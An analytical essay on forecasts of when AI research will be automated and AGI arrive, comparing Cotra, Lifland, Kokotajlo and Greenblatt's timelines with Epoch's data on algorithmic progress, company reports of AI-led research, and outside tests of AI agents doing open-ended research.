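Cotra, who now works at METR, also moved to forecasting automated research directly. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every domain by the same date, mainly through research being automated in the middle of the year and a very fast takeoff following.

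In the same set of predictions, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by December was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of the year. Some people had told her that her 10% probability of automated research in 2026 was too high, but after the new result she decided to keep it. She considered automated research a lot more likely within three to five years.

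Cotra's reasons bear on the disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo. A one-hour job, such as fixing one bug, is hard to divide because every step depends on the one before. A month of programming splits more easily, and a project that takes one person years is mostly a collection of jobs that last a few weeks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. That would favour Kokotajlo's horizon of about a year over Lifland's 125 years. Cotra doubted that this approach would work completely, because splitting a six-month project into clean pieces might itself be a two-month task.

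She later explained why her 25% threshold needed replacing. When a milestone is only a few years away, she argued on Planned Obsolescence, a change in its definition can double or triple the median forecast. She proposed three levels, which apply to any kind of work:

- **Adequacy:** AI can keep the work going without people, however badly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the work more than losing all the people.
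- **Supremacy:** the work would go better without people, as in chess.

Harvests would collapse without farm machinery, but it has not even reached adequacy, because nothing would grow if people stopped farming. Cotra thought AI was already very close to adequacy in AI research, and that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy and supremacy within another year. Her median for parity in AI research was early 2030.

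Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast nearly the same milestone, with a median of early 2031. He gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%, where full automation means that firing every human researcher would slow progress by only 5%. Before February 2026, he had given full automation by that date about a 15% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, Clark 2026). The gap between his forecast and Greenblatt's is too large for differences in wording alone to explain.

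### Forecasters who date both milestones

Five forecasts give a median for the automation of coding or research and another for a broader ability. "Gap" is the difference between them.

| Forecast | Coding or research | Broader milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | AGI, 2031 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | TED-AI, December 2030 | about 1 year |
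| Lifland, January 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2032 | TED-AI, January 2035 | 2.5 years |
| Cotra, spring 2026 | Parity in AI research, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 | 2.5 years |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | TED-AI, about mid-2034 | 3.5 years |

All of them put AI research first, the opposite of the order AI researchers gave in the 2016 survey. The gaps are also short. Cotra's involves the most additional work, since AI production includes mining, power plants and chip factories. She expected AI that had taken over AI research to learn such work from far less data than current systems need. AGI defined by cognitive work alone would probably arrive between her two dates.

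In January, Lifland forecast a shorter gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI than his model's medians, which were about five and a half years apart, because the model leaves out AI that improves chips, builds factories and enlarges the economy. Kokotajlo's gap is shorter than Lifland's because he expects AI to improve faster at research taste. When Lifland put his own lower estimate of that rate into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

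Even these gaps overstate how long the forecasters expect to wait between milestones. Greenblatt's medians are three and a half years apart, but his median time from one milestone to the other is about 1.75 years, assuming parity comes before 2035. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose automated research is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 10 years, and AGI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 8 years later. The median wait between them is 2 years. The nine equally likely arrival times for AGI are 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 18 years, with a median of 10. The two medians, 4 and 10, are therefore 6 years apart, three times the median wait.

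The same effect appears in the 2025 benchmark method. Lifland's median estimates for the seven gaps add up to 42 months, but the median of the total would be longer, because any of the gaps could take much longer than its median.

### Why panels of AGI forecasters cannot be lined up with these dates

Most panels forecast only milestones broader than automated coding and research. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered TAI, and in late 2025 a combined forecast from the sites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

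A late median date for AGI, such as 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, is consistent with different views about automated research. One forecaster might expect automated AI research in 2045 and AGI two years later. Another might expect automated research in 2030, then 17 years of slow progress because experiments need scarce chips. Only the second rejects the argument that automating AI research is nearly enough to reach AGI. A survey could separate the two views by asking for both dates and the expected wait between them.

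The milestones differ too, because TED-AI covers only cognitive work and the AI Impacts questions also cover physical work. A forecaster could accept Lifland's 2035 for TED-AI and still think that machines won't be able to do every job until the 2040s, without disagreeing about AI research.

The forecasts also make different assumptions about disruptions and deliberate slowdowns. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown by governments or companies. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Greenblatt allowed for ordinary regulation but mostly not for an aggressive attempt to slow AI down. A panel member asked when AGI will arrive has to account for all of these possibilities, and so should give a later date than these forecasters even if they all agree about the technology.

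Lifland, Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Cotra all work full time on the risks or measurement of advanced AI, and they read and adjust to one another's forecasts. Kokotajlo lengthened his AI coding trend partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so their similar dates are not independent evidence. The FutureSearch forecasters, who were outside this group, looked at the same benchmark method as Lifland in 2025 and put the superhuman coder four years later than he did.

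## What the record to late 2026 says about the forecasts

Agreement among forecasters who read one another is weak evidence, but enough time has passed to check the older forecasts against events. Cotra and Davidson had to assume how fast spending would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve, and researchers have since estimated all three rates. From 2022, Cotra also expected coding models to speed up AI research before AI could do science in general. AI companies now publish figures relevant to that prediction, and a few outsiders have run their own tests.

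### The input that was furthest off

Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten relies on John Crox's comparison of the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and FLOP would get cheaper. They left out the length of training runs, which was also growing. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is 200%, or a tripling every year.

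Alexander traced the error to the image classifier study that Cotra had started from. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, depending on how much room there is for improvement. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task with little room left, while frontier AI had much more room to improve.

By Epoch's figures, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander thinks correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones.

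He probably understates the error in physical compute. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but this looks like a slip, because 3.6 is also his figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's inputs for the medium-horizon anchor imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, with physical compute growing 1.7-fold and algorithms contributing a factor of 1.4. Epoch's rates for both are about twice as high.

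By 2025, Cotra's forecast had built up an error only in algorithms. She assumed slow progress in algorithms from 2020, and if Epoch is right, they were about 40 times better by 2025 than she had expected. For physical compute, she had allowed for a steep rise to a $1 billion training run before growth slowed in 2025, and spending may yet slow to the pace she forecast.

### What the error was worth in years

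In the worked example for Cotra's 2020 forecast, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date of 2045. The table changes only the speed of algorithmic progress and keeps her assumptions about spending and hardware. The 16-month halving time comes from image classifiers, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the faster and slower measured rates, among others.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Source of the rate | Date if gains have no limit | Date with Cotra's 1,000-fold limit |
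|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cotra's assumption for this anchor | 2043 | 2045 |
| 1.5-fold | Measured on small models | 2042 | 2045 |
| 1.7-fold | Image classifiers, halving every 16 months | 2039 | 2045 |
| 2.5-fold | Measured at the scale of the largest models | 2034 | 2045 |
| 3-fold | Epoch's estimate for the main training run | 2033 | 2045 |
| 10-fold | Highest estimate, for all methods combined | 2027 | 2045 |

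The error in the rate therefore did not change the date by itself, because Cotra also limited the total gain. Without the limit, Epoch's rate brings the date forward by 12 years, to 2033, and removing the limit alone accounts for only two of those years. The 2033 date requires algorithms to be a million times better than in 2020. If they improved threefold a year, they would have passed Cotra's limit during 2026, so the next few years should show whether any such limit exists.

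Physical compute matters almost as much in this calculation. If it grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 and algorithms improve at Cotra's old rate, the date is 2035. With Epoch's rates for both and no limit, it is 2030, the same as in Crox's version of Davidson's model. At the hardware prices Cotra assumed, the 2035 training run would cost about $25 trillion, so that case is not a realistic forecast. The 2030 run would cost about $200 billion, close to her ceiling of 1% of US GDP.

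The lower threshold probably mattered less than the error in algorithmic progress, which made a difference of up to 12 years. Together with shorter horizons, the lower threshold accounted for roughly four to seven of the ten years by which Cotra moved her median in 2022. The two effects also overlap, because reducing the compute required brings a date forward by less when compute grows faster. Cutting the horizon from nine hours to three minutes reduces the compute required by a factor of about 160. Compute takes between five and six years to grow by that factor at Cotra's rates and about two at Epoch's.

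Cotra's lowest training requirement, the GPT-N anchor, is about 3e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and she took it seriously once the target was AI research. At Epoch's rates, a $1 billion run reaches the equivalent in the middle of 2025. No company had automated AI research by then, and none has claimed to since. Developers need time to build a model and put it to work, but more than a year has passed, so either the anchor is too low or Epoch's rate is too high. The short-horizon anchor becomes affordable only around the end of 2026, so it has not yet failed in this way.

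Alexander ruled out the shortest anchor for a different reason. METR's tests show that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet it is not AGI. But METR's time horizons are not the effective horizons in Cotra's formula. A model trained on short examples might still learn to do long tasks, so METR's results don't rule out that anchor.

### Whether better data would have been enough

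One reader of the review suspected that Cotra's 2020 answer came from social pressure. The reader argued that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. The reader pointed out that her 2022 changes moved in the same direction as opinion around her and did not include faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from, and that her date would have been much too late even if she had rounded its result up.

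The table partly supports each of them. Using the image-classifier rate unchanged and without a limit would have given 2039, so her two cautious judgements made the forecast date about six years later. But 2039 is still nine years later than the date from Epoch's inputs, and no study available in 2020 would have removed that difference.

Two years after the forecast, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that it was overconfident because it treated the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. He also correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than it assumed. Using a range of rates would have left the median much the same but put more probability on early dates, which might have warned readers. The original model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

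### What counts as a better algorithm

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the blog post that put gains from core learning methods at only about 30% a year, also disputes the threefold rate. It argues that Epoch's method counts the same invention more than once. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A developer who switched to the transformer in 2018 and afterwards only bought more chips would then seem to have made another tenfold improvement in algorithms.

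The post's best example is nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively divides as follows:

- cheaper hardware, 6-fold
- better learning methods, 5-fold
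- code tuned to the hardware, 2.5-fold
- better training data, 8-fold

The learning methods alone improved by about 26% a year, close to what Cotra assumed. Including tuned code and better data raises the rate to about 93% a year. The division is a guess, but it shows how much the rate depends on what is counted.

The wider definition is the right one for Cotra's 2020 question because she needed to know how fast the compute required for a given ability falls, and better data lowers that requirement just as a better learning method does. As long as developers keep scaling up, her forecast date also changes little whether the gain from a larger transformer counts as better algorithms or as more compute.

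The distinction matters much more for the claim that automated researchers could keep progress going on a fixed number of chips. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which the available compute limits the gains from better algorithms, so progress stalls when compute stops growing. But it also notes that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies were building large models, and that they might look for different methods if compute were fixed.

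### What AI companies measure

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies, which define the measures and collect the data themselves.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate these shares. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. These findings are compatible, because even if AI did 26% of the tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast.

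Measures of code output are much higher. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because people have to review what Claude writes. The same formula predicts this, since writing code faster moves the bottleneck to the next slowest step.

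Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and held 53 long interviews. In a later survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR doubted that such surveys are reliable, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI made them less productive.

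METR also objected that Anthropic's risk argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. That possibility is central to Cotra's argument, and a company that looks only for full automation could miss the speedup.

OpenAI used a different milestone, an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, describes how the company uses AI in its own research and says the company has reached this goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* defines the intern as a system that carries out clearly specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

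An intern of this kind falls well short of Cotra's threshold, because somebody else has to choose and define the task. Even with a defined task, it often needs help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That figure measures how long agents run, so it can include time spent on unnecessary experiments.

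### What happened when outsiders set the questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can do the part of the job that an intern's supervisor does. They gave an AI agent the main question from each of two research papers that were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers on the web. One of each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference submission.

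The two questions were how to describe and control the personalities that language models take on, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model is meant to handle. For each, the agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself, GPUs for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

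The research was much worse. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders rejected both outright. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors first tried, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results, and wrote papers about what did not work. In one run the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Software that reviewed the drafts identified many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

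This weakens one of Cotra's reasons for expecting early automation. She thought an AI could make progress by trying many ideas, even with modest judgement about which were promising. These agents could run the experiments, but had too little judgement to tell whether an idea was bad or had just been tested badly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclosed. The team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic restricts that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

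In Anthropic's own comparison, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Making a good decision at a single step may be much easier than noticing, over several days, that a project needs to start again.

A Redwood Research post reported a similar split between engineering and research. The test system did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects. On a hard AI research task, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, because it was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. Most AI research at companies either takes expensive experiments to check or needs judgement, so the post predicted that strength on easily checked programming would bring only a moderate speed-up.

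But the two rejected papers should not be given too much weight because, according to the same post, much of the progress at AI companies comes from fairly routine research, which very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how far frontier development depends on open-ended research. Their result is strong evidence against full automation by mid-2026 but much weaker evidence against a large speed-up.

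### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues estimated the size of the speed-up in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model it does so if the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimated this at about 1, because algorithms and research effort had both grown roughly threefold a year.
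2. How much research effort grows when AI gets better.
3. How much better AI gets when algorithms improve. They measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put it at 6.5. Algorithms that are ten times as efficient add about 15 points to the index.

Nobody has measured how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, but the required increase was calculated to be at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

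They then estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. For the gain to be 15% per point, productivity would have to have risen more than ninefold over the same period.

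The 9% estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, and it applies to engineers' work, which is only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort and compute the rest, engineers who are four times as productive multiply the total by about 1.6, which works out to 3% per point rather than 9%.

Other assumptions give a higher figure. An average over 16 points doesn't show when the gains came. If the first eight points brought nothing and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure is 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and his colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

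The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra got wrong. At tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table above, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% would be enough. At 1.5-fold a year, the required gain rises to about 40%. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on an estimate about which researchers still disagree widely.

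Their paper also challenges the assumption that better AI research leads to better AI in general. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a benchmark quickly shows whether a change worked, while its other abilities improve slowly for lack of suitable data. Progress could also come in spurts. If a training run has two stages that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total cost by at most half. Either problem would leave Cotra's threshold unchanged but lengthen the time between automated AI research and transformative AI.

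### Whether AI research came first

By October 2026 no company had automated AI research as a whole, but AI had taken over much of the programming in AI research before it could run a research project in any science. Cotra expected that order in 2022. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did not, and expected their own job to be among the last automated.

Programming is not unique to AI research, though, and AI is also advancing in other fields where work can be tested quickly. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Claude designed working proteins that attach to 14 of 15 chosen targets. R&D World reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, up from 24.7% for Fable 5. Both results come from Anthropic, which built the models, and neither involved choosing an open-ended research question.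 But they suggest that AI's progress depends more on how easily people or programs can check the work than on the field.

The clearest evidence against Cotra's order would be AI completing open-ended projects in biology or chemistry that specialists accept, while still failing at comparable projects in AI. Researchers have begun running tests in the natural sciences like those of Kirgis and colleagues, so the comparison may soon be possible. If AI reached that standard in all these fields at about the same time, AI research would need nearly the same abilities as science in general, and reaching the lower threshold would take only slightly less compute.

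Her claim about speed could be wrong even if the order is right. Claude could come to lead most of Anthropic's research while algorithms still improved no faster than the growth in staff and chips would explain. Automating the researchers would then not be enough to speed up progress, because scarce compute, slow human review or a shortage of good ideas would be holding it back.

A late date for automated AI research would be harder to interpret. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. If they do, automated AI research could arrive years after it became technically possible, and the delay would provide little evidence of how much compute it needed.
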